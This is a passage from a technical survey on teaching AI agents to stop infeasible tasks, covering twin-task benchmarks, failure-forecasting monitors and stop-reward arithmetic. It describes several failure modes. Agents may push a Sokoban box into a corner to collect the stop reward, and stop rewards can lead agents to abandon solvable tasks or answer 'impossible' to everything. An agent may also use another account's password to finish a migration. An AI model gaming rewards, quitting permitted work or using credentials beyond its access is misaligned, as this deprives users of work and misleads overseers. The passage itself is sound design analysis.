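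To build a pair, they look for an exchange that raises the success rate by at least 50%, and they label the conversation through that exchange "terminate". They replace only that last exchange with one that leaves the success rate below 30%, and label the new version "continue". GPT-4o writes a short explanation for each label, and they train the model on the conversations, explanations and labels.

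Ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of unpaired examples taught the model to stop more readily as the conversation grew longer, whatever had been said. After training on pairs, the probability of stopping jumped at the exchange that supplied the missing information. Liu, Qu and colleagues illustrate this with only three conversations, but it is consistent with their finding that the pairs improved stopping more than the written explanations did. On skin conditions, which were new to the models, the model trained on pairs still did better than a rule that stops after a fixed number of questions, while ordinary fine-tuning did worse.

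In mathematical reasoning, changing a single step seldom changed the outcome, so a longer stretch of the solution had to be cut. Agent tasks will also need longer cuts when the evidence builds up slowly, for example over several failed writes. The medical pairs also leave out the doubtful cases in between, where an agent most needs a well-calibrated estimate.

Two benchmarks apply the twin design to agents with tools. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in only one respect, either the request, the environment or a tool. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores 0%, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. In only 97 of the pairs does the agent have to use a tool before it can see the difference. The rest test whether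 an agent should start a task rather than when it should stop.

In *HERA*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) always keep the request the same and change only the environment, which suits a test of timing better. They improved the software around the model, such as its prompts, tools and control logic, without changing the model's weights. On 60 new pairs, correct stops rose from 61.7% to 83.3% and completed tasks from 68.3% to 76.7%, so the agent was not simply stopping more often on every task. They added new training tasks only if the current agent failed to stop on enough of the infeasible ones, so the training pool got harder as the agent improved.

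Both teams also look for alternative routes that FeasiGen can miss. Luo and colleagues have a reviewing model check whether an agent could still finish the altered task in an unintended way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues have a model from a different family search for counterexamples to the claim that the agent should stop, and they replay the solvable half of each pair to make sure it works. Three annotators judged 94% to 98% of the sampled pairs well designed. These checks provide good evidence but not proof, because a reviewer can miss a route.

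### Dead ends that a program can prove

In some puzzles, it is possible to prove that the task has become impossible. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until each one stands on a target. The player can push a box but can't pull it, so a box pushed into a corner that is not a target stays there, and the level is lost even though the player can keep moving. *PACE* (2026) contrasts this with sliding-tile puzzles, where a player can reverse any mistake.

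*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a solver that treats each combination of player and box positions as a state and explores states in order of the number of moves needed to reach them. The paper uses it to keep only solvable levels, but it can also prove that a level has no solution, because the number of states is finite and the solver can run out of new ones without reaching the goal. With 30 floor squares and three boxes there are at most 109,620 states, which a computer can search easily. With 60 squares and six boxes there are about 2.7 billion, so exact labels are practical only for small levels unless the solver recognises deadlocks early.

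Running the solver after every push gives the exact turn at which the level became unsolvable. Strictly speaking, t* is the same turn, because the player sees the whole board. But while a box in a corner is an obvious deadlock, others can be found only by searching thousands of positions. A designer who wants a fair t* might therefore count only deadlocks that match a short list of known patterns.

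Players also usually cause the dead ends in Sokoban, so an agent can push a box into a corner just to collect the stop reward. This is its best strategy if the level is hard and a correct stop earns more than the agent can expect from trying to solve it. Starting the agent on a board that is already lost avoids the problem, and so does having the environment introduce the obstacle.

Without training, models rarely recognise that a task is provably unsolvable. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents faced planning problems with formally defined rules, some of them unsolvable. They recognised the unsolvable problems in only 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those 32 were on one problem in which no gripper can ever pick up a ball. They wrongly judged a solvable problem to be unsolvable once in 1,440 attempts. False aborts are therefore almost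 absent before training, and a designer who measures only infeasible tasks could easily miss them as they emerge during training.

Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, study dead-end states, from which every possible course of action leads to a bad ending. They stress that the environment signals the bad ending when it comes but not the dead end, which may be much earlier. An infeasible task fits this definition if the state includes the number of turns left. In the migration, the run is in a dead end from the start, and the bad ending comes at turn 40.

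*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021), a study of patients in intensive care, turns the definition into a test. It assigns a reward of −1 to a bad ending and 0 to everything else, with no discount for delay. If V is the value of a state under the best possible choices from then on, −V is the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending and 1 + V is the highest achievable probability of a good one. V equals exactly −1 only in a dead end.

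When a task is possible but too hard for the present agent, V is above −1 even if the agent always fails, because V assumes the best possible choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) similarly notes that values based on the current policy can make safe states look like dead ends when the agent has explored them too little.

For a coding task nobody knows V, so a designer must estimate it or build the obstacle in.

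### Ten versions of the migration

The specification below turns the migration into training tasks. In a normal run, the agent reads the old layout and writes its script in turns 1 to 5, copies 25 batches of records in turns 6 to 30, checks them in turns 31 to 33, and switches the application to the new tables at turn 34. It can reach the database only through one tool, and the database accepts one batch per turn. The agent still has a limit of 40 turns.

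| Version | Obstacle | Takes effect | t* in a normal run | What the agent finds at t* in the solvable twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The database tool can only read | Before turn 1 | 0 | The tool can read and write |
| 2 | The account is read-only until tomorrow, and the login message mentions it | Before turn 1 | 1 | The login message grants write access |
| 3 | The account is read-only until tomorrow, and only the permission record shows it | Before turn 1 | 8 | The record shows write access, and a lock then clears |
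| 4 | The database accepts one batch every two turns until tomorrow | Turn 12 | 12 | The slowdown ends at turn 16 |
| 5 | An administrator withdraws write access until tomorrow | Turn 13 | 15 | As in version 3 |
| 6 | A source table has vanished, and no backup contains it | Turn 18 | 19 | A backup contains the table |
| 7 | As in version 5 | Turn 20 | 22 | As in version 3 |
| 8 | The disk is full, and nobody can add space until tomorrow | Turn 24 | 25 | The agent's own temporary files fill the disk, and it may delete them |
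| 9 | As in version 5 | Turn 28 | 30 | As in version 3 |
| 10 | A new rule requires approval for the switch, and nobody can give it today | Turn 34 | 35 | A colleague on duty can approve it |

Version 4 is infeasible because of the budget. By turn 12 the agent has copied six batches, and the other 19 would take 38 turns, but only 29 remain. The twins all fit within the budget, since none needs more than 37 turns.

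The evident turns run from 0 to 35, so the agent cannot tell from the turn number when to stop. Versions 5, 7 and 9 put the same obstacle at different points, so the trainer can check whether the agent gives up later when it has already copied more records. The twins also expose lucky stops, because an agent that quits version 7 at turn 10, before anything has gone wrong, will also quit the twin at that turn, which is a false abort.

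Before training, the designer should run a complete solution on every twin and search every blocked version for another way to complete the task. No file should contain a password for an account with write access, unless the task is meant to test whether the agent looks for one. The section on training covers what share of all training tasks should be infeasible.

The t* column assumes that the agent retries a refused write once and then looks up the cause. Other agents will behave differently, so a program should set t* from each log, at the first reply that contains the decisive fact. In version 3, an agent that reads the permission record at turn 2 has a t* of 2. An agent that keeps retrying the write without ever reading the record would have no t* under this rule, so the program also needs a fallback, such as the streak of three failures that Chen and colleagues use for the dead sandbox.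 The locks in the twins must then clear after two refusals, because otherwise a third refusal would not show that the task is impossible.

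## Predicting failure from an unfinished run

In the ten versions of the migration, a program can find t* in the log because the designer planted the obstacle. Most runs that a trainer collects have no planted obstacle. The log of a failed run may show 40 turns and a failed test without marking the turn after which failure was foreseeable. The trainer has to estimate that turn, usually by scoring every prefix with the chance that the run will still succeed. If the score drops after turn 8 and never recovers, turn 8 is a reasonable estimate of t*.

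### How a prefix gets a score

Most scoring methods start from finished runs. The trainer cuts each run after every turn and labels each prefix with whether the whole run succeeded or failed. A classifier trained on many of these pairs estimates the probability of success from the turns so far. The labels take little work to produce because nobody has to annotate individual turns.

Labeling each unfinished prefix with the run's final outcome is also crude. If an agent spends 40 turns on a database migration that it cannot complete because its account is read-only, the run yields 39 unfinished prefixes labeled "failure". The first five show only the agent reading a table layout and writing a script, which is also how solvable migrations begin. Suppose half of all migrations have a read-only account, the agent completes 80% of the others, and the two versions look identical until the permission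 check at turn 8. The best possible estimate of the chance of success is then 40% through turn 7. After turn 8, it is 0% with a read-only account and 80% otherwise. If a classifier's estimate falls before turn 8, it has found an incidental clue that correlates with failure, such as the wording of the request.

A common measure of these classifiers is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but the stopping rule compares a probability with a threshold, so it also needs the probabilities to be accurate. A classifier that ranks runs perfectly can still lead to wrong stopping decisions if it reports a 90% chance of failure as 50%.

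### Asking the agent itself

The simplest way to predict failure is to ask the agent. Lin and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each model first worked through its tasks while the system logged every turn and its cost. The researchers then showed the model prefixes of its own log, one at a time, with a summary of what it had spent by that point. For each prefix, the model gave either a range for the remaining cost or the answer "impossible", meaning that it could no longer finish within the budget. The researchers asked these questions after the run because answering them uses tokens, which would otherwise count towards the cost of the task.

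The four environments were Sokoban, a search task (Search-R1), repairs of real software bugs (SWE-bench) and a simulated warehouse business with limits on time, storage and spending. The warehouse task has no natural success or failure, so the researchers paired each logged run with a cash target and resource limits, chosen so that half of the runs would fail to meet them.

On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts turned pessimistic only in the last 20% of the budget. A migration agent that followed this pattern would give up at about turn 33, some 25 turns after t*. The cost ranges were too low more often than too high for every model in every environment.

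Models that were better at the task were not necessarily better at forecasting (the correlation was about 0.35), and more evidence did not always improve forecasts. When the researchers counted all turns instead of only the first, Gemini's combined accuracy score for its forecasts on Sokoban rose by 21.9 points, while Qwen's on SWE-bench fell by 12.5 points.

The signal was still good enough that stopping at the first "impossible" saved compute for a loss of a few points of success. The results differ a lot between environments:

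| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs, by model | Wrong "impossible" answers, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 2 of 1,677 |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 15 of 2,843 |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0 of 2,560 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 545 of 6,399 |

97% of the wrong answers came from the warehouse. Its resource limits were often only slightly above what the run used, so many successful runs looked close to failing. The warehouse's true error rate is probably higher than the 8.5% in the table, because the denominator, 6,399, is about the number of all warehouse prefixes, and half of those belong to runs that failed.

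These rates are measured per prefix, but a single wrong "impossible" ends the whole run. If a model wrongly answered "impossible" on 3% of prefixes, independently, a run that would have succeeded after ten prefixes would have a 26% chance of being aborted. In practice the errors clustered in a few runs, so fewer such runs were lost than this calculation implies. A designer should still ask for the false-abort rate per run before comparing two forecasters.

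### Teaching a model to make the estimate

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these forecasts on one-box Sokoban puzzles. They tested it on 380 positions, half of them from runs that succeeded within the budget.

| Training | Accuracy | Feasible positions recognised | Impossible positions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 46.3% | 4.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |
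| Supervised fine-tuning | 91.1% | 95.3% | 86.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 90.0% | 92.6% | 87.4% |

The untrained model was less accurate than a coin toss. Fine-tuning on 794 examples with correct answers raised its accuracy to about 90%. The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability and mainly needed to learn the right answer format. Accuracy stayed about the same after reinforcement learning, but the cost ranges improved.

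With reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning, the model collapsed to answering "impossible" to everything. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2, while a range on a feasible position earned up to 1.8, but only if it contained the true cost and was narrow enough. Since half the positions were impossible, always answering "impossible" earned 0.10 on average, compared with 0.021 for the untrained model. To beat 0.10, a model that always gives a range must earn about 11% of the maximum reward on feasible positions, and the untrained model earned about 2%. Giving up was therefore the best policy for the untrained model, even though the reward for it was only a ninth of the maximum.

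One faulty run shows a second weakness of that reward. The model learned to give a single number instead of a range. It correctly distinguished feasible from impossible positions 90.5% of the time but earned 0.088, less than the model that always answered "impossible", because a single number scored zero.

The 90% figure applies to small puzzles. The same training on SWE-bench produced a model that was 28.9% accurate and gave a valid answer only about half the time. Trained models kept 17–36% of the reward when the researchers moved them between Sokoban and Search-R1.

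### Reading the agent's internal state

A language model holds a long list of numbers, its hidden state, at every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes those numbers as input. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes to predict failure within the first six rounds of a run, a round being one turn. They placed a gate at each round, and a run continues only if it passes all of them. They build this cascade as follows:

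1. Record the hidden state at the last token of each of the agent's first six actions, over many runs.
2. Fit one probe per round to predict failure. Score each run with a probe that has never seen its task.
3. Choose for each gate the share of successful runs it must let through, such as 98%. Set the gate's threshold so that even a cautious statistical estimate of that share meets the target.
4. Try all 46,656 combinations of six such shares on separate tasks. Among those that keep enough successful runs overall, take the one that saves the most compute.

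The last step is necessary because errors accumulate across gates. If two gates each pass 98% of the runs that would succeed, together they pass 98% when they stop the same runs, but only 96% when they stop different ones. With six such gates, the worst case is 88%. The designer therefore sets a target for recall, which here means the share of would-be successes that pass every gate.

To get a formal guarantee, the designer then freezes the cascade and runs it on fresh tasks. If all n successful runs in that sample survive, the true recall is at least 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing 95% recall this way takes at least 59 successful runs, 98% takes 149, and 99% takes 299, however good the probes are. The savings the paper reports come from a cascade with a two-point safety margin instead of this guarantee. Its average recall on test tasks stayed within 2.4 points of the target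 in all 24 configurations.

Ruan and colleagues tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on a crafting game and a simulated web shop.

| Target recall | Tokens saved by the cascade | Tokens saved by the best single gate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25–60% | 3–40% |
| 95% | 14–45% | 1–26% |
| 97% | 7–32% | 0–16% |

The cascade did better because the signal appears at different times. On the crafting game, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B already had an AUROC of 0.86 after the first action. In the web shop, the AUROC of the probe for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 at round 1 to 0.90 at round 3. When the signal is weak, the gates stop almost no runs. In a harder household simulation, the cascade saved 10.7% with one model and 1–4% with another that rarely succeeded.

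An AUROC of 0.86 after one action is a doubtful basis for estimating t*. The agent has hardly had time to meet an obstacle, so the probe is probably detecting that the task is hard for this model. Knowing this helps save compute, but it differs from what an agent learns by reading a permission record.

### Monitors that see only the transcript

Many developers rent a model through an interface that hides its internal state, but they can still use an outside monitor that reads only the actions and replies. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 61,315 short excerpts from coding runs. Each excerpt contains the step number and the last three actions with their replies, and every excerpt from a failed run is labeled "abort". An ensemble of five models checks the run at step 5 and then every three steps, and ends it when the average probability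 of "abort" passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on successful runs so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of them.

They tested the monitor on two sets of software repair tasks, SWE-bench Verified and the costlier SWE-bench Pro, using two agents with different models. The 5% limit did not carry over.

| Benchmark and agent | Successes stopped | Failures caught | Change in cost per solved task |
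|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

The monitor separated GPT-5.6 Luna's failures from its successes about equally well on both benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.61. However, it stopped 28% of successful runs on Pro and only 1% on the other benchmark. Successful runs on Pro are longer, with a median of 16 steps against 13, which gives the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. The monitor's scores may also shift between benchmarks.

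Liang and colleagues give a formula for when stopping pays. Let g be the share of the agent's cost that stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r the share of successes lost (in this formula only, not the stop reward). Then

cost per solved task, relative to no monitoring = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

so the monitor pays for itself when g > m + r. This explains why a better judge can lose money. Claude Opus 5, asked to judge the same excerpts, had the best ranking on Verified with an AUROC of 0.75. It avoided 16% of the agent's cost but spent 45% on judging, which raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

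However, the formula counts a lost success only as lost compute. On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, 144 runs would have produced a correct repair. The monitor stopped 40 of them and saved about 45% of the total cost. That is a good trade only if a correct repair is worth less than about 1.6 times the average cost of producing one. For most users a repair is worth more than that, so the monitor causes a net loss despite the 24% saving in cost per correct repair.

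*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents FailFast, a much smaller monitor with 0.6 billion parameters. Its input is the bug report and the agent's eight most recent steps. It is trained on each run's final outcome and on a measure of progress. To measure progress, the researchers replayed the commands of each training run, extracted the unfinished patch after each step, and ran the tests to see how many failing tests it already fixed. FailFast raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, when its scores are noisy, and it stops a run only after several warnings.

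With a limit of 5% on false aborts, FailFast caught 23–35% of failing runs across four different agents and saved 15–20% of all tokens, although it was trained on only one of the agents. A rule that uses only the number of steps saved 10–12%. So a good part of the saving comes from failed runs being longer, and using the run's text adds the rest, mainly by stopping runs earlier. At a limit of 25%, FailFast caught 68% of the failures of the agent it was trained on and saved 49% of tokens, but 41% of the runs it stopped would have succeeded.

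### Comparing a run with others on the same task

In GRPO the agent attempts each task several times, so the trainer can compare an unfinished run with finished runs of the same task. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) uses this comparison in a system called Precog-RM. A standard text encoder turns every action and reply into a vector, and a small network turns the sequence of vectors into a single point. The network learns to place successful runs of a task near each other and away from failed ones. For a new task, the system separately averages the points of a few successful runs and a few failed ones. It then scores an unfinished run by which average it lies closer to.

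The system stops a run when it is confident of success or of failure. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of runs in a customer-service benchmark, predicted the outcome correctly for 84% of those, and saved 20% of all steps. On a benchmark of function calls, it stopped 37% of runs, predicted 90% of those correctly, and saved 16% of steps. On medical diagnosis, it did no better than chance.

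Gill and colleagues then used the system in GRPO training of an 8-billion-parameter model on customer service, giving each stopped run its predicted outcome as the reward. Training without early stopping raised the success rate from 20.8% to 35.0%. The least aggressive stopping setting saved 10.1% of the training compute and reached 35.6%. A more aggressive one saved 47.3% and reached 31.9%, which keeps 78% of the improvement, and the most aggressive saved 63% but reached only 28.3%. With three repetitions per setting and a spread of three to four points, the lower success rate at 47.3% savings could be noise or a real drop.

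This reduces the compute needed for training but does not teach the agent to stop, because the controller ends the run from outside and assigns a reward of 0, the same as for a full-length failure. It also doesn't help with the read-only account, because when every run in a group fails, there are no successful runs to compare with.

### Which forecaster to use

The table shows what each method needs and risks, but it cannot be used to rank the methods because the studies calculate savings with different denominators.

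| Forecaster | What it needs | Successes lost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own estimate (Lin and colleagues) | An extra question at each turn | 1.6–4.2 points of the success rate | 28–64% of tokens on failed runs |
| Internal probes (Ruan and colleagues) | Access to hidden states, and runs of the same agent with known outcomes | About 5%, by choice | 14–45% of all tokens |
| Outside monitor (Liang and colleagues) | Thousands of finished runs of similar tasks | 0–28%, against a limit of 5% | From 0.2% more to 31% less per solved task |
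| Outside monitor (Wang and colleagues) | Finished runs, and tests that can score unfinished patches | About 5%, by choice | 15–20% of all tokens |
| Comparison with other runs (Gill and colleagues) | Successful and failed runs of the same task | Up to 6.7 points less success after training | 10–63% of training compute |

An agent's own estimate of whether it will fail needs no training, but it comes late and tends to be too optimistic. Liang and colleagues come closest to comparing such estimates directly with an outside monitor. When GPT-5.6 Luna judged runs by the same model on SWE-bench Verified, it ranked failures about as well as their small monitor (AUROC 0.60 against 0.62), but its checks cost $4.18 instead of $0.44.

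Internal probes seem to detect failure earliest. At 95% recall in the web shop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B saved 41.6% of tokens, while a classifier that used only outward signs, such as token counts and error messages, saved 9.9%. Those signs were simple, though, and none of these studies compares a probe with a fine-tuned text monitor on the same runs. A trainer using probes would also have to refit them and their thresholds as training goes on, because each update changes the model's hidden states.

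As the agent improves, a larger share of an unchanged monitor's stops also become false aborts, even if its error rates hold steady. Suppose the monitor stops 30% of the runs that would fail and 5% of those that would succeed. If the agent fails on a third of its tasks, 75% of the stopped runs would have failed. Once training has cut failures to a tenth of tasks, only 40% would have, so most stops are false aborts.

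### Good forecasts can still raise the bill

*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, October 2026), a controlled study, tested the effect of using forecasts to steer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as it worked in a terminal. At fixed moments, such as after two failed commands in a row or when the agent asked to finish, a controller could let it continue, end the run, or advise it to investigate, change approach or verify its work. One controller followed fixed rules, one was a small language model, and one was Jev, a cheap model that returns a probability for each option. A placebo picked options at random, at the rates Jev had picked them in earlier runs. The study covered 21 tasks with three attempts at each per arm, for a total of 315 runs.

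| Controller | Pass rate | Cost relative to no controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 1.00 |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | 1.24 |
| Small language model | 76.2% | 1.47 |
| Jev | 73.0% | 1.19 |
| Placebo | 71.4% | 0.98 |

Jev best predicted whether a run was ready to finish, with an AUROC of 0.78 against about 0.6 for the rules and the small model. But it was badly calibrated. Its average probability that the work was complete was 0.50, while 87% of those runs passed. It therefore recommended another check in 29 of 53 cases, and 23 of those 29 runs were already correct. Most of the extra cost came from longer runs overall, probably because Jev also kept advising the agent to investigate or change approach.

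Only abandoning a run could have saved much on hopeless tasks, and no controller did so in any of the 315 runs. On one task, all 15 attempts continued until they hit a time or cost limit. Jev's probability of abandoning hardly separated failing runs from successful ones (AUROC 0.55), so a lower threshold alone would not have fixed this. The study is small, 14 of its 21 tasks were easy, and it cannot rule out a modest effect on the pass rate. The evidence that Jev increased cost is stronger, since it was more expensive on 15 of the 21 tasks.

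### Predicted failure is not infeasibility

The most serious objection to using these forecasts in a reward is that a failure label shows only that this agent failed on this attempt within this budget, not that the task was infeasible. Liang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a run labeled as a failure might have recovered if it had continued differently.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent can sometimes complete a task even when its current run is going to fail. After FailFast stopped a run, they restarted the same model on the same task with a fresh budget. With their 27-billion-parameter agent, the second attempt succeeded for up to 20% of the stopped runs that would have failed, and for up to 29% when the agent could also see the code edits from the stopped run. At the 25% limit on false aborts, restarting with those edits raised the overall success rate from 66.6% to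 71.8% and used 44% more tokens. Restarting does not help when the task is impossible, as with the migration on a read-only account.

Gill and colleagues ran each task ten times and discarded the tasks where every run failed or every run succeeded. The model had therefore completed each remaining task at least once, so every failure their system predicts is on a task the model can complete.

Suppose an agent completes 15% of a certain kind of difficult but solvable migration, and a monitor correctly forecasts 15%. The designer gives a reward of 1 for success and 0.3 for stopping whenever the forecast is below 20%. The average reward for trying is only 0.15, so training teaches the agent to stop on all of these migrations. It no longer practises them, and its success rate falls to zero. If the designer then retrains the monitor on recent runs, which are all failures, it forecasts 0%, and stopping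 looks even better justified. A more accurate monitor would not help, because the forecasts were correct throughout. The monitor was trained to predict whether the current agent would succeed, when the stop reward should depend on whether the task can be completed.

Outcome labels can also wrongly mark a run as a success. If an agent finds another account's password and uses it to complete the migration, the tests still pass. A monitor trained on such runs learns to predict success when a refused write is followed by a search for passwords.

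Forecasts trained on outcomes remain useful for ending runs from outside to save compute, and for choosing which failed tasks a person should inspect. For a stop reward, the designer can train the same kind of classifier on different labels, using tasks whose evident turn t* is known. A prefix of an infeasible task gets the label "feasible" before t* and "infeasible" from t* onward. Every prefix of the solvable twin gets the label "feasible", even if the agent failed the twin through lack of skill. None of the monitors above was trained on such labels, so nobody knows yet how well the classifier would transfer from planted obstacles to natural ones.

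## Setting the reward for stopping and the cost of each step

When a trainer knows the evident turn of a task, the reward for stopping can depend on when the agent stops. Using the migration example, we can add one part of the reward at a time and calculate, at each stage, how good the agent must be at a solvable task before trying gives a higher expected reward than quitting.

The reward for success is 1 throughout. On the read-only account, t* is 8 as before. The solvable task is a smaller migration that takes 20 turns when the agent succeeds and runs to the 40-turn limit when it fails.

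### A flat stop reward and a step cost

Suppose the trainer gives a stop reward r of 0.3 for any stop on any task and subtracts a step cost c of 0.005 for every turn, including the turn on which the agent stops. On the read-only account, a stop at turn 9 scores 0.3 − 9 × 0.005 = 0.255, a stop at turn 40 scores 0.1, and a run that reaches turn 40 without stopping scores −0.2. These scores rank the three runs correctly, whereas the success-only reward gave all three 0.

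On the solvable migration, success at turn 20 scores 0.9, failure at turn 40 scores −0.2, and quitting on turn 1 scores 0.295. If the agent succeeds with probability s, an attempt scores 1.1s − 0.2 on average, which equals the score for quitting when s = 0.45. The agent therefore scores higher by quitting at once on every solvable task where it succeeds less than 45% of the time. At a success rate of 40%, for example, an attempt scores 0.24 on average, so training pushes the agent to abandon the task.

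The general break-even point is

s* = (r + c·(F − 1)) / (1 + c·(F − S))

where S is the turn at which a successful run ends and F the turn at which a failed one ends. Here the numerator is 0.3 + 0.195 and the denominator is 1.1. The stop reward therefore accounts for 27 of the 45 percentage points and the step cost for the other 18.

If the trainer gives the stop reward only on infeasible tasks, r disappears from the calculation for solvable tasks and the break-even point falls to 0.195/1.1, or about 18%. The remaining 18% comes from the step cost, which is 0.005 for quitting at once and 0.2 for a failed attempt. The scores on the read-only account stay the same.

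| Reward | Stop at turn 9, read-only account | Stop at turn 40, read-only account | Success rate below which quitting a solvable task pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| r = 0.3 on any task | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% |
| r = 0.3 on any task, c = 0.005 | 0.255 | 0.1 | 45% |
| r = 0.3 on infeasible tasks only, c = 0.005 | 0.255 | 0.1 | 18% |

The agent does not see the label, however, and at turn 1 it cannot tell the read-only account from its solvable twin. If both versions are equally common, quitting at turn 1 earns 0.295 on one and −0.005 on the other, or 0.145 on average. Working until the permission check, then stopping or continuing depending on the result, earns 0.55s + 0.0275, where s is the agent's success rate on the solvable twin. That is better than quitting at turn 1 only if s is above 21%. The trainer can remove the incentive to quit early by giving no reward for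 a stop before t*. Quitting at turn 1 then earns −0.005 on both versions, and waiting for the check is better at any success rate.

### What a step cost does on its own

A standard textbook example shows how a step cost can change an agent's behaviour while its goals stay the same. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes a grid of three rows and four columns with one wall. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Each move also gives a small negative reward, which is the step cost.

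*Matlab Code Listing*, a teaching script, solves this grid for a cost of 0.04 per move. The square to the left of the bad exit is then worth 0.66, because the agent moves up and around to the good exit. Without slips, the bad exit is one move from that square and gives a total reward of −1 − C, where C is the cost of a move. The good exit is two moves away and gives 1 − 2C, so the bad exit is better once C exceeds 2. With slips, the longer route takes more moves on average, and solving the grid gives a threshold of about 1.65. At a cost of 2 per move, entering the bad exit is worth −3.57 and heading for the good one is worth −3.84, so the agent takes the bad exit because it is closer.

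An agent with a stop action can quit on any turn, as if every square in the grid were next to an exit. No trainer would penalize each turn by 1.65 when success earns 1, but an agent takes many more turns than the grid requires, so a small penalty has the same effect. The table shows the break-even success rate on the solvable migration when quitting earns zero reward.

| Step cost c | Cost of a failed 40-turn run | Success rate below which quitting pays |
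|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 0.005 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 98% |

These figures apply when a failed attempt always uses all 40 turns. An agent that gives up at turn 25 if it hasn't finished loses less. With c = 0.005, it should try whenever its success rate is above 12%.

The trainer also has to decide which moves to penalize. According to a comment in its code, *gridworld.py*, a program for the same kind of grid, penalizes leaving a square, while the textbook penalizes entering one. Here, the trainer has to decide whether stopping counts as a turn and is penalized like one. This changes the scores by only 0.005, but the rule must be the same for every way a run can end, or the agent will prefer the ending with no penalty.

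Step costs have had similar effects on language models. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search engine. When rewarded only for correct answers, the model soon searched on almost every question, and about half of its searches came after it had enough evidence. A fixed penalty on search calls made the model search less, but its accuracy stayed below that of the unpenalised run. Training collapsed around step 250 because the model stopped making searches it needed.

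Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, provide a cleaner comparison. They train models to make several tool calls in the right order, and part of their reward credits each required call the model makes. Extra calls can only raise that credit, so they subtract a penalty proportional to

max(0, n − B) / B

where n is the number of calls the model made and B is an allowance. With their settings, B is the number of calls in a reference solution plus half as many again, so a task that needs four calls allows six before any penalty. They then retrained one model, Qwen3-4B, without the penalty and with a penalty that starts at the first call beyond the reference solution.

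| Penalty on calls | Multi-turn function calls (BFCL) | Customer service (τ²-bench) | Tool-use skills (T-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the allowance | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| From the first extra call | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On two of the three benchmarks, the penalty without an allowance did worse than no penalty. The differences of about a point could be noise, but the drop from 29.0 to 22.4 is less likely to be. The penalty may have lowered scores because an agent needs some calls that no reference solution contains, such as checking a permission.

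Tang, Yang and colleagues derive the search allowance from the model's own runs. For each question, they collect one group of runs with search and another without it. If the model answers reliably without search, every search is penalized. If only the runs with search succeed, the penalty applies to searches beyond the fewest that any correct run used. Otherwise, searches are not penalized. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and it starts only when accuracy on a validation set has stopped improving. On seven question sets, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question, compared with 49.8% and 2.19 searches for the most accurate competing method.

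On the solvable migration, this rule would penalize a run that succeeds at turn 26 for taking six extra turns if another run in the group succeeded at turn 20. A failed run would receive no penalty, so the rule could never make quitting better than trying. It also doesn't encourage stopping on the read-only account, where no run succeeds and so no turn is penalized.

### Paying for timing

In the staged reward, the step penalty makes stopping late worse than stopping early, but it also makes solvable tasks less rewarding to attempt. The trainer can encourage early stopping and avoid most of this side effect by reducing the stop reward as the detection delay grows.

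Research on early warning systems offers a formula for this. Losada and Crestani (2016), in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*, consider a system that reads a person's posts in order and has to flag signs of depression as early as possible. Their early risk detection error, ERDE, assigns a cost to each outcome:

| Outcome | Cost in ERDE | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
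| False alarm | c_fp | Stop on a solvable task |
| Missed case | c_fn | No stop on an infeasible task |
| Correct alarm after k posts | lc_o(k) · c_tp | Stop on an infeasible task |
| Correctly no alarm | 0 | No stop on a solvable task |

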